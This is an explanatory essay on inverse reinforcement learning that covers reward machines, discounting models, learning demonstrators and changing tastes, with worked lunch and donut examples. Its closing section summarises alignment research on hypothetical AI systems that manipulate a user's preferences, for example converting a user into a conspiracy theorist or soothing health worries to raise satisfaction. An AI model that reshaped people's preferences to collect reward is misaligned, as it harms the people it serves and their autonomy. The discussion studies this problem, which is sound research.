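If the state includes both yesterday's bar and today's, a reward of 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat fits perfectly. Both bars offer the same prospects from tomorrow onward, so tomorrow's lunch is worth exactly 1 more if it is a change. After discounting, taking the door to the other bar is worth 0.9 more, and the person takes it 71 percent of the time.

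The observer could also have kept the bars as states and given a reward of 0.9 for using the door to the other bar. This reproduces the same behaviour but makes a different prediction if a builder swaps what lies behind the doors. Because the reward is attached to particular doors, the model predicts that the person will keep using them and so stay at the same bar 71 percent of the time. The model that includes yesterday's lunch in the state and rewards change predicts that the person will use whichever door now leads to the other bar. If the person likes variety, this second prediction is right, which is an advantage of including yesterday's lunch.

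### What the larger state costs

The larger state also has a disadvantage. For any number k, the observer can add

k × (1 if yesterday was noodles) − 0.9k × (1 if today is noodles)

to the reward without changing the person's behaviour. This is another case of potential shaping: a noodle lunch costs an extra 0.9k on the day and earns k the next day, when it has become yesterday's lunch.

| Yesterday, today | Reward for a change | The same reward with k = 10 |
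|---|---|---|
| Noodles, noodles | 0 | 1 |
| Noodles, salad | 1 | 11 |
| Salad, noodles | 1 | −8 |
| Salad, salad | 0 | 0 |

The two columns fit the observed choices equally well, as does the column for any other k, even though the last column seems to describe someone who loves going from noodles to salad and hates going back.

This happens because the four states are no longer all linked, in the sense of Corollary 4. Someone at the noodle bar today can choose between "noodles, noodles" and "noodles, salad", but not a state that begins with salad. The observer can therefore compare only states with the same lunch yesterday. If there are n bars and each can be reached from all the others, the pairs fall into n separate groups. Longer memories create more groups. With two bars and a record of the last ten lunches, including today's, there are 1,024 states in 512 groups.

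The value of k has no effect on predictions about the swapped doors, because today's lunch becomes yesterday's lunch wherever the doors lead. But it does matter if the series of lunches ends. If the person is at the salad bar with one lunch left, they should still choose noodles 71 percent of the time, but the reward with k = 10 predicts that they will do so less than 0.1 percent of the time. The value of k also matters for comparing how good the person's noodle days and salad days are.

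The observer can get rid of k by assuming more about the form of the reward, for example that it is a fixed amount for noodles plus a fixed amount for a change. A change must then add the same amount whether it is from noodles to salad or from salad to noodles. In the fitted rewards, having salad today is worth 1 + k more if yesterday was noodles, and having noodles today is worth 1 − k more if yesterday was salad. These amounts are equal only if k is 0, so the reward is identified up to a constant. The person gets 1 for a change and nothing extra for noodles.

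### Whole histories as states

If we keep adding memory, the state eventually becomes the whole history. The reward for each step can then be the amount that step adds to the history's utility, which reproduces any vNM utility, as described earlier. Bowling and colleagues warn that this generally requires complete memory of the past, so a person or an observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

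If the state is a person's whole history, an observer also has almost nothing to learn from, because no history occurs twice and there are no repeated choices to count. We can always explain a year of lunches by giving a reward of 1 to each lunch the person had, after exactly the lunches that came before it, and 0 to everything else. This reward fits whatever the person did, but it doesn't help us predict what they will do tomorrow.

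A summary of the past is often enough. For the person with the square-root utility, the state needs to include only their total pay so far. After 30 days, this reduces the billion or so possible histories to 31 possible totals. The reward for being paid $100 is then

√(total + 100) − √total

and the same totals come up again and again in different people's records.

#### Converting between rewards and utilities

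In *Utility versus Reward function*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong studied how far rewards and utilities are interchangeable. In his setup, a reward depends on the history of what the decision-maker has seen and done so far, and a utility depends on how the whole world turns out. Since the decision-maker is part of the world, each possible world contains a complete version of that history.

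If the number of steps is fixed, we can convert rewards into a utility and a utility into rewards. To turn rewards into a utility, we add up the rewards in each world's history. To turn a utility into rewards, we pick any policy and track the utility we would expect if the person followed it from each step onward. The reward for each step is the change in this expectation. These rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting expectation, so maximising them leads to the same choices as maximising the utility.

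For example, suppose someone has two lunches and gets a utility of 1 if they are different and 0 if they are the same. If the reference policy is to toss a coin each time, the expected utility is 0.5 both before and after the first lunch. The first lunch therefore has a reward of 0, and the second has 0.5 if it is different and −0.5 if it is the same. If the reference policy is always to choose noodles, the expected utility starts at 0 and rises to 1 if the person has salad first. That first salad then has a reward of 1, and a second salad has a reward of −1. Both sets of rewards rank the histories identically, but when salad is followed by noodles, the coin-toss policy gives the positive reward to the second lunch and the noodles policy gives it to the first. So even if we knew someone's vNM utility over histories completely, we couldn't tell from it how much each moment was worth to them.

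The conversion is less reliable when the steps never end. Armstrong shows that every bounded, discounted reward has an equivalent bounded utility. The reverse holds if the distant future affects the utility less and less, but the rewards may grow without limit. Suppose a noodle lunch on day t adds 1/t² to someone's utility. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for noodles on day 200 has to be about 35,000 to contribute that amount.

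If the utility doesn't give less and less weight to later events, the conversion can fail completely. Armstrong's example is a utility of 1 for choosing action a forever and 0 for ever choosing b. If the reference policy is always to choose b, the expected utility is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 and the rewards no longer favour a. Changing the reference policy to always choosing a solves this, because the first b then receives a penalty. The problem is harder to solve when the utility is 1 for having noodles infinitely often and 0 otherwise, because no finite number of lunches changes that utility.

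People have a finite number of lunches, so the finite result is the relevant one for them. Armstrong points out that this result assumes the person calculates every expectation perfectly.

### Whether a utility over histories rules anything out

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that the vNM theorem alone implies very little about how an intelligent system will behave, because the outcomes can be histories. Imagine someone who pays a dollar to swap noodles for soup, another to swap soup for salad, and a third to swap salad for noodles. These preferences are circular if the outcomes are dishes, which violates transitivity. But if the outcomes are histories, having noodles after three swaps is different from having had noodles all along, and the person may enjoy swapping. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, so a prediction requires an assumption that isn't in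 the theorem, such as that the person cares only about which dish they end up with.

One reply is that people who use the theorem to predict behaviour always meant the outcomes to be states of the world, not histories. But this is an extra assumption, and it may not be enough. A detailed state of the world includes the person's memories, their receipts and the three missing dollars, so it almost never recurs either. So the states have to be coarse, and someone has to decide which details to leave out.

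Some also defend utilities over histories as a way to represent what we want, even if these utilities don't predict anything. A reader's comment on *Utility versus Reward function* gives a case where this seems necessary. One world may be better than another because its people are happier, but it would still be terrible to kill everyone in the worse world and replace them with happier people. A utility function based only on the final population would assign higher utility to the world after the replacement.

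The most important reply for IRL is that we should prefer simple utility functions. "They like variety" is much simpler than a list of 365 lunches, and it lets us predict what the person will do tomorrow. Critics answer that the vNM axioms don't favour simple utilities. They add that some people are easier to describe with rules. For example, "never lie" is a simple policy, but the corresponding utility function over histories may be complicated.

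I think Shah is right about the theorem, and that simplicity is still the best available way to get predictions. A state-based reward with a small set of states is a simple utility over histories, so an observer who chooses the states is making a judgement about simplicity. We can test that judgement by its predictions, but the axioms don't support it.

### Reward machines

An observer can assume that the person keeps track of a few facts, rather than remembering nothing or everything. A reward machine represents this memory as one of a small number of settings, called nodes. Each state of the MDP has a label, such as "noodles" or "salad". At each step, the current node and the new label determine the reward and the next node.

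The variety-seeker needs two nodes, one for "last had noodles" and one for "last had salad". If the machine is at the first node and the next label is "salad", it gives a reward of 1 and moves to the second node. If the next label is "noodles", it gives 0 and stays put. The reward depends on the past, but adding the current node to the state gives an ordinary MDP that we can solve in the usual way.

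#### A Bayesian method

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a reward machine from behaviour alone. Their data record what the demonstrator did in each state and all the labels up to that point. The method works like this:

1. Pick a machine at random, with a given number of nodes and a given list of possible rewards.
2. Run the recorded labels through the machine to find which node it would have been at when the demonstrator made each choice.
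3. Solve the combined MDP, and use the soft-max rule to calculate how probable the demonstrator's choices were.
4. Randomly change some of the machine's rewards and transitions, and repeat the calculation for the new machine.
5. Move to the new machine if it is better, taking into account a prior that favours zero rewards and staying at the same node. Sometimes move even if it is worse.
6. Repeat thousands of times, making smaller changes and accepting fewer bad moves as the search goes on, and keep the best machine found.

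This kind of search is called simulated annealing. Accepting bad moves early on helps it escape from machines that are better than all their neighbours but worse than the best one. In early experiments, Topper and colleagues found that changing only one entry at a time was not enough. They also look for a single best machine instead of averaging over many rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian method does, because it is unclear what the average of two machines would be.

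They tested the method on three small grids, with a noisy program as the demonstrator. In the first, the program had to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it got wet, it had to dry off with a towel before reaching the station. In the second, it had to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The third was the same as the second, except that strong coffee earned a reward of 2 and weak coffee earned 1.

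| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the demonstrator on the coffee tasks because it followed the inferred reward without the noise. However, only the machine for the basic coffee task was exactly right, and high scores in the original environment hid mistakes in the machines for charging and for two kinds of coffee. In the charging task, the machine rewarded charging while wet, because the demonstrator rarely did this and so gave little evidence about it. The learner still scored perfectly because there was no water on the best route, but it could do badly on a grid where there was. With two kinds of coffee, the machine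 treated stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee as if it turned the coffee weak.

#### Finding the size of the machine

Topper and colleagues had to set the number of nodes themselves. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) instead start with one node and add more until the machine can account for the behaviour. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different sequences of labels, those sequences must lead to different nodes. Each such pair becomes a constraint, and a logical constraint solver looks for a machine that satisfies them all. A standard IRL method then finds the rewards.

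With n states and at most u nodes, it is enough to know how the demonstrator acts after every possible sequence of up to n × u² labels. For a robot with four nodes that patrols four rooms on a grid of 16 squares, that limit is 256 labels, though sequences of up to six were enough in practice. But the method assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action after each sequence. In real data, the action frequencies after two sequences will almost always differ slightly by chance, so the observer needs a statistical test to decide which differences to treat as real.

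The smallest machine that fits also may not be the demonstrator's own. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. The true machine had four nodes. The method found more than 1,000 four-node machines that fit, and also a three-node machine that was unique except for the names of its nodes. The robot acted at random both after succeeding and after passing through the forbidden arrangement, so its later behaviour did not distinguish the two outcomes.

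These methods require someone to supply the labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that learns the labels together with the reward machine, using only the sequences of states. An observer of the lunches wouldn't have to decide in advance that it matters whether a bar serves noodles. They would still have to decide what to record, though, and if they didn't record the weather, they couldn't use the method to learn that the person likes soup when it rains.

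### Evidence from animals and people

Biologists face the same problem. Some models of animal behaviour predict each action from the one before. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) notes that fitting these models into reinforcement learning requires including previous actions in the state. It also notes that such models describe what an animal does without explaining why.

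Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, infer rewards that depend on the last L states an animal was in. In their model, the animal also switches between hidden modes, such as looking for water and heading home, each with its own reward. The animal's location affects when it switches. For example, a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water will probably look for something else to do, while one that has been away for a while may be thirsty again. On two datasets of real animal behaviour, the model did better than models without history.

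This is good evidence that memory helps to describe animals' behaviour, but it doesn't show that their rewards depend on the past. A mouse's recent locations may be a stand-in for its thirst, and an observer who could measure thirst directly might not need the history. Ke and colleagues describe their model as the first in IRL with history-dependent policies and rewards, but Topper and colleagues had already inferred history-dependent rewards from behaviour, though only from simulated demonstrators. Adding memory of this kind also increases the number of states quickly. In a maze with 100 locations, remembering the last two gives 10,000 states and remembering the last four gives 100 million.

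There is less evidence about people. Lazzati and Metelli's small survey is a reason to include a running total in the state when the rewards are sums of money, but we can't use it to decide what the state should record about past lunches.

### How to choose the states

There is no formula for choosing the states, but an observer could proceed roughly as follows.

1. Start with the smallest set of states that predicts where each action leads. Then list facts about the past that the person might care about, preferably by asking them. Leave out anything they didn't know when they chose. Use descriptions that can recur, such as "days since they last had noodles", and not dates or complete sequences.
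2. For each fact on the list, compare the person's choices in the same state when the fact is true and when it is false. If the choices differ, add the fact to the state. With 20 irrelevant facts and the usual 5 percent threshold, we should expect about one to look important by luck, so check any that pass on new data.
3. Run the test for a state-based reward as well, because the comparison in step 2 can miss a preference about the past. The variety-seeker leaves the noodle bar 71 percent of the time whatever they ate the day before, so their choices never reveal that yesterday's lunch belongs in the state. Only the failure of the state-based test shows that something is missing. It could be memory or a reward for the action itself, and the best way to find out is to change where the actions lead.
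4. Use each version of the model to predict choices that weren't used to fit it. For the variety-seeker, 100 new choices will typically be nearly 10,000 times as probable under the reward for change as under the coin toss that the bars alone predict. If an extra fact doesn't improve the predictions, leave it out.
5. Count the groups of linked states. Each group after the first adds a number that the person's choices can't determine. If the observer's question depends on these numbers, they need to restrict the form of the reward, as with the fixed amounts for noodles and for a change, or find another kind of evidence.

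The amount of data also limits how much memory is worth adding to the state. In a year of daily lunches, each pair of yesterday's and today's bars comes up about 91 times on average. If the state records the last six lunches, each state comes up fewer than six times on average, and if it records the last nine, there are more states than lunches. An observer should include far fewer than nine lunches, even if the person remembers all nine.

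Adding more memory to the state may also be the wrong fix. If someone's choices in the same state drift steadily over months, the observer could always fit the past choices better by adding the date to the state. But the date never recurs, and the person's tastes may have changed.

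## Dealing with discounting and with tastes that change

Suppose someone plans every Monday to have salad on Thursday, but every Thursday they have noodles. They might give extra weight to immediate rewards, or they might have two aims, one more long-term than the other. If this happened only in their first month in town, perhaps they were still learning what the food was like, or perhaps they stopped liking salad. A fixed reward with a constant discount factor can't represent any of these cases properly, but each case leads to a different mistake and needs a different remedy.

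### Choosing a constant discount factor

Even when a person's discount factor γ is constant, it causes a difficulty because the observer needs a value for it. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is about machines that act in someone's interests, describes γ as a free parameter that one must either assume or fit.

The discount factor is hard to fit because γ appears in Cao and colleagues' condition for a state-based reward only as a multiplier of v(s). If we replace 0.9 with 0.1 and multiply every v by 9, the condition still holds. So if a state-based reward fits someone's soft-max choices in an endless series with one discount factor, a different state-based reward fits them equally well with any other discount factor. The person who goes left 71 percent of the time could have γ = 0.9 and value noodles at 1 more than salad, or have γ = 0.1 and value them at 9 more.

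Assuming the wrong discount factor can change the model's predictions as well as the units of reward. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, simulated a decision-maker with a discount factor of 0.35 who chose a nearby reward of 1 over a more distant reward of 10. A standard IRL method that assumed a factor of 0.9 estimated the nearby reward at −0.1 and the distant one at 9.9, so the fitted model wrongly predicted that the decision-maker would head for the distant one.

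Giwa and Lee then estimated the reward and the discount factor, γ, together. In small simulated grids, their estimates of γ were generally within 0.03 of the true value. To do this, they assumed that the probability of a whole run rises exponentially with its discounted return. Their simulated demonstrators also had a constant discount factor, which people may not have.

### Discounts that depend on the delay

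Someone who divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay in days, prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, because 15/2 = 7.5. But they prefer 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten days, because 15/12 = 1.25 and 10/11 ≈ 0.91. With a constant daily discount factor γ, the first choice requires 10 > 15γ, so γ must be below 2/3. The second requires 10γ¹⁰ < 15γ¹¹, so γ must be above 2/3, and therefore no constant discount factor can produce both choices.

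This is hyperbolic discounting, named after the shape of the curve. On the tenth day, when the choice is between 10 now and 15 tomorrow, the person takes the 10 after all. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict between plans and later choices in 1955. How the person behaves in the meantime depends on whether they expect the change. A naive planner expects to stick to today's plan, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts what they will do later and plans around it.

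Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built both planners into a model that an observer can fit. They gave the action value an extra argument, d, for how far away the choice is:

Q(s,a,d) = r(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of Q(s′,a′,d+1)

Here k sets how steeply the person discounts, and d is 0 when the person acts. The two planners differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. The naive planner predicts it using d + 1, as if the next step will still be one step away when it arrives. The sophisticated planner uses d = 0, because the next step will be the present by then.

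#### A walk past a donut shop

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with people walking to a meal. The example here uses a similar map with made-up numbers. Two identical donut shops are 3 and 4 steps away, and a meal at either is worth 10. A meal at a vegetarian café is worth 24. The café is 6 steps away by a route that passes the further donut shop, or 7 steps by a route that avoids it. In this example, k is 1 and there are no random errors.

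At the start, the nearer donut shop is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the café is worth 24/7 ≈ 3.43 by the short route, so a naive planner sets off for the café. At the door of the further donut shop, a donut is worth 10 and the café, now 2 steps away, is worth 24/3 = 8, so the planner stops for a donut.

A sophisticated planner knows that the short route will end in a donut, which is worth only 10/5 = 2 from the start. The long route to the café is worth 24/8 = 3, so they take that.

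An observer who assumes constant discounting can't explain the naive planner's walk, because someone who just wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. With the right model, the observer can use the same walk to bound v, the value of the café. The person set off for the café because v/7 > 2.5 and gave in because v/3 < 10, so v is between 17.5 and 30. The sophisticated planner took the detour because v/8 > 2.5, and needed it only because v/3 < 10, so v is between 20 and 30.

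#### Fitting the model

Evans and colleagues start with a prior over the person's rewards, beliefs, planning type, discounting and randomness, then use the observed walk to calculate how probable each combination is. The observer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which kind of planner the person is. Each restaurant has both an immediate and a delayed reward, so the model can represent food that is tempting at the door but less good afterwards.

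In one case, the person ate donuts on two walks and took the long route to the vegetarian café on the third. A model that assumed no time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the third walk as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

They also asked people to interpret the walks. The 120 people in the first experiment had already seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that the walker's beliefs were accurate. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, above others such as wanting variety.

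The second experiment gave no such background, and 71 people wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, the person who ate at the further donut shop may not have known about the nearer one, and the person who took the long route may have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model's three most likely explanations matched the participants'.

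In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks that included two donut meals, and 54 percent inferred that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this could easily be an even split. Still, if people simply counted meals, nearly all of them should have said the walker preferred donuts.

These experiments show that people infer temptation from behaviour much as the model does. They don't show that either is right, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

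We can conclude that the walker "prefers" the café only if we also ignore their discounting. While standing at the door of the donut shop, the walker does value the donut more. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted reward as what the person values and the steep discounting as a bias. That seems right for a smoker who wishes they could quit, one of their examples, but much less obviously right for someone who is happy to live in the present.

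In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) applied a standard method to simulated hyperbolic planners that did not account for their discounting. The bias considerably distorted the recovered rewards for both naive and sophisticated planners.

### How common hyperbolic discounting is

Halevy's experiment, described earlier, in which students chose between payments in two sessions four weeks apart, suggests that people often break plans for reasons other than hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter with stable tastes should be more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones, and equally impatient in both sessions.

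Of the 61 students who ranked the same dated payments differently in the two sessions, only 3 fitted this description. Another 25 had stationary preferences, but those preferences changed between sessions. An observer who saw only that these 25 broke their plans, and fitted a hyperbolic curve, would have got the cause wrong.

The opposite error is also possible. In the first session, 22 students were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones, which is usually taken as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. But 8 of them made the same choice about the distant payments when those payments became immediate. Halevy suggests that students like these may not have trusted the experimenter at first. A payment today is more certain than one in four weeks, but if the money is still on offer after four weeks, waiting one more week adds little risk. If so, their impatience was about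 risk, and they had no reason to change their minds later.

Students in this experiment knew they would choose again, and that a coin toss would decide which session counted. Some might have repeated their choices to hedge, so Halevy ran a second version with 59 students who didn't know what the later session would involve and were paid based only on their later choices. The results were similar. Twenty-five students were time consistent, and only 5 had the pattern that hyperbolic discounting with stable tastes predicts.

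These choices were all about money. Halevy discusses a study by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that found people were inconsistent about when to do tedious work but consistent about money. He suspects that the study's design caused the difference, because participants made their first choices about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. If he is wrong, hyperbolic discounting may be more common in choices about things like lunch than in choices about money.

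### Two concerns with different discount factors

A person can also break their plans when each of their concerns has a constant discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because the person cares mostly about playing today. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. The person adds the two discounted totals.

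| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so they play again. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

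An observer who assumes a fixed reward with one discount factor will conclude that someone who always plays likes play more than work. Yet every day, that person would rate a life of work three times as highly as a life of play.

#### Why the combined reward needs a memory

The best plan is to play on the first day and work on the second, although the two choices differ only in what came before. To follow it, the person has to know whether they have already had their day of play. An MDP with a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time in a given state. So no reward for work and play that ignores the past can make playing exactly once better than every such policy.

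Pitis proves a general version. Suppose a person's preferences on each concern satisfy the vNM axioms and are time consistent. We want their combined preferences to have the same properties, and we want the person to be indifferent between two plans that are equally good on every concern. If the concerns can have different discount factors, no Markov reward meets all these conditions.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the values for each concern. If a change to tomorrow's plan matters only for work, its value today is 0.9 times its value tomorrow, so the combined discount factor must be 0.9. If a change matters only for play, the factor must be 0.5. It can't be both, and letting it vary with the state or the action doesn't help, because both changes can follow the same step.

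The solution is to change the weights over time by multiplying each concern's weight by its own discount factor after each step. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, they have weights of 0.5 and 0.9 after the first day. Working from the second day on is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the person prefers to work, as they had planned.

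This is a form of state augmentation that adds only one number to the state for each concern, however long the history is. The person's ranking of plans on the first day is a vNM utility over histories, and ordinary rewards can represent it once the state includes these numbers.

But an observer who sees only the daily choices won't find that utility. A procrastinator who gives both concerns equal weight every morning never uses the memory and always plays, just like someone who sees no point in work. The observer could tell them apart by offering a contract that forces them to work from tomorrow. The procrastinator would sign it today, because it raises the value of their future from 1.00 to 3.20.

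### People who are still learning

A demonstrator who is learning can also make different choices over time while their tastes stay the same. Giles and Chan (2020) point out in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that most IRL methods assume the demonstrator's policy is fixed, and they ask what happens when it changes.

A beginner's choices are sometimes better evidence of their preferences than an expert's. Suppose there are two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. But a beginner who presses the left button, gets an apple and presses left again probably likes apples, and one who switches to the right button probably doesn't.

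Giles and Chan found the same effect in a problem with four possible rewards that differed only by potential shaping. An observer can't tell such rewards apart by watching the choices of someone who has settled into a soft-max policy. But the simulated learner began with all its action values at zero and updated them from the rewards it received, so the shaping terms affected its choices before they cancelled out. After 500 runs of the less random of two learners, an observer who knew how it learned was almost certain of the true reward.

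In a larger test on a 5 × 5 grid, learners were more informative than experts when both chose quite randomly, but less informative when both made fewer mistakes. With 25 possible rewards, the observer started with a probability of 4 percent for the true one. An observer who wrongly treated a learner as an expert barely improved on this after 181 runs, and one who treated an expert as a learner did about as badly.

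If the observer knew that the demonstrator was learning, being somewhat wrong about how mattered less. When the demonstrator's learning rule was halfway between two standard ones, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent over most of the range of rules it might assume.

The demonstrators were all simulated, and the observer knew what they believed at the start. With a real person, the observer would be uncertain about both the starting beliefs and the learning rule. The results still support the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. An observer who wants to use a standard method on the lunch data should probably leave out the first few weeks after the person moves to town.

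### Tastes that drift

If the person knows both bars well but no longer likes noodles, the reward itself has to change. An observer could fit a separate reward for each date, but this leaves extra free numbers at every date, as the three-day visit showed. So the observer needs to assume something about how tastes change.

Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow took this approach to mice in a maze in 2022, in what they called dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. The goals stay fixed and their weights vary over time:

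rₜ(s) = w₁(t) g₁(s) + w₂(t) g₂(s) + …

For a mouse, g₁ might be 1 at the water and 0 elsewhere, and g₂ might be 1 at the nest. If the mouse loses interest in water, w₁ falls, but g₁ stays the same because the water hasn't moved. Estimating how the weights change is a much smaller problem than finding a new reward for every location at every moment.

The weights also need a smoothness prior, which is an assumption that they usually change only a little between one step and the next. A common version is a random walk:

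w(t+1) = w(t) + a random change with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

If τ is 0, the weights never change and the reward is fixed. If τ is very large, each day's weight depends only on that day's data, which is too little to estimate the weight reliably.

The answer can depend heavily on τ. In an earlier example, the gap between the two doors' values fell from 3.18σ over the first 50 visits to 0.58σ over the last 50. If τ is 0.05σ per visit, the typical change over 50 visits is 0.05 × √50 ≈ 0.35σ, so a fall of 2.6σ would be more than seven standard deviations. The fitted weights would understate the change, and some of it would be counted as chance. If τ is 0.3σ, the typical change is about 2.1σ and the fall is unremarkable. An observer can choose τ by checking which value best predicts choices left out of the fit.

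A random walk also poorly describes a sudden change, such as one caused by food poisoning, because it spreads the change over the days before and after. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises random walks as too restrictive and criticises methods that need to know in advance how many different rewards the person has had. It instead looks for the explanation with the fewest switches between rewards, or for rewards that share a small set of features. If the person in the example switched once, after visit 50, two numbers describe all 100 visits.

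Both assumptions are ways to choose among rewards that fit the observed behavior. If the person's tastes drift slowly, a method that favors few switches will tend to find too few changes, and each will look too abrupt.

#### Thirsty and tired mice

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applies the idea of switching between rewards to data from 20 mice, which moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a maze with 127 locations. Half of the mice had limited access to water beforehand. The method assumes that a mouse has a few intentions, each with its own reward, and infers the rewards and when the mouse switches between them.

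For the mice with limited water, it found one intention that led to the water by the shortest path and another that led back towards the entrance. The researchers named these "thirsty" and "tired". The mice began by looking for water and gradually returned to the entrance as they got enough. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) presents a more recent model of switching intentions.

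This account of a mouse's day is sensible, but the mouse's tastes may not have changed, because thirst could be part of the state instead. The same goes for a person who wants lunch at noon but not at two. Describing the change as one in the reward or in the state makes little difference to predictions, as long as the observer can track whatever is changing.

An observer must also decide whether the person expects their tastes to change. Someone who still prefers noodles on Wednesday may buy lettuce that day if they know they will want salad by Thursday, but won't if they don't foresee the change. An observer who makes the wrong assumption will misread the purchase and may infer that the change happened earlier or later than it did.

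### Telling these explanations apart

Asking a few well-chosen questions can distinguish these explanations when a record of lunches can't, which is often. The main questions are Halevy's. One postpones both options by the same amount, and the other repeats the original question some weeks later.

| Explanation | If both options are postponed equally | If the same question comes up weeks later | A further check |
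|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | The choice can reverse | Same answer | The choice can reverse even if both options serve the same concern |
| Two concerns with different discount factors | The choice can reverse if the options serve different concerns | Same answer | The choice doesn't reverse if both options serve the same concern |
| Learning | The choice need not reverse | The answer changes, then settles down | Telling the person the facts changes their answer at once |
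| Changed tastes | The choice need not reverse | The answer changes | Telling the person the facts makes no difference |

For example, the procrastinator prefers one day of play today to one and a half tomorrow, because 0.5 is more than 0.5 × 0.75. They also prefer one day of play ten days from now to one and a half days of play eleven days from now. A hyperbolic discounter who prefers the smaller amount today may well prefer the larger one when the choice is between ten and eleven days from now.

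These checks can mislead. Someone who is short of cash one week will look as if their tastes have changed, and someone who distrusts the experimenter will look like a hyperbolic discounter. It is also hard to tell learning from changing tastes when people are learning about themselves. Giles and Chan give the example of someone who doesn't know how much they like a genre of music until they have tried it. Nobody can tell them in advance, and once they have listened to a lot of it, it may be impossible to say whether they already had the taste or acquired it by listening.

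### Whose tastes count

Even a perfect record of how someone's reward changed wouldn't settle which reward to call their utility function. This matters if a machine uses the answer to decide how to help them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food, so the assistant has to choose which of the two requests to follow.

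The problem is worse if the assistant can influence what Alice wants. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP. It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which determines their current reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the state. We could treat θ as part of the state, as with the mouse's thirst, and get an ordinary model that predicts behaviour. But this wouldn't tell us which value of θ we should use to evaluate the result, since the same event can be good under one value and bad under another.

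Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob's original reward function gives −100 for being shown them, and his new one gives 100. If we add up the rewards Bob has at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. This is better than leaving him alone, so the best policy by this total is to convert him.

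Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a machine could have.

| Objective | Which reward function judges each moment | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person has at that moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The one they end up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | The one they started with | Can stop people from changing their minds, or lead them into a life they come to dislike |
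| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people to improve their tastes, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but the machine must leave the development of their tastes unchanged | Often allows almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking only one step ahead | Makes the machine less capable, and can still favour influence |
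| Privileged reward | One that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | All of them, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Using the initial reward can be unsafe, even though the machine seems to gain nothing by changing it. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A machine that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although his later self rates every day of it at −10.

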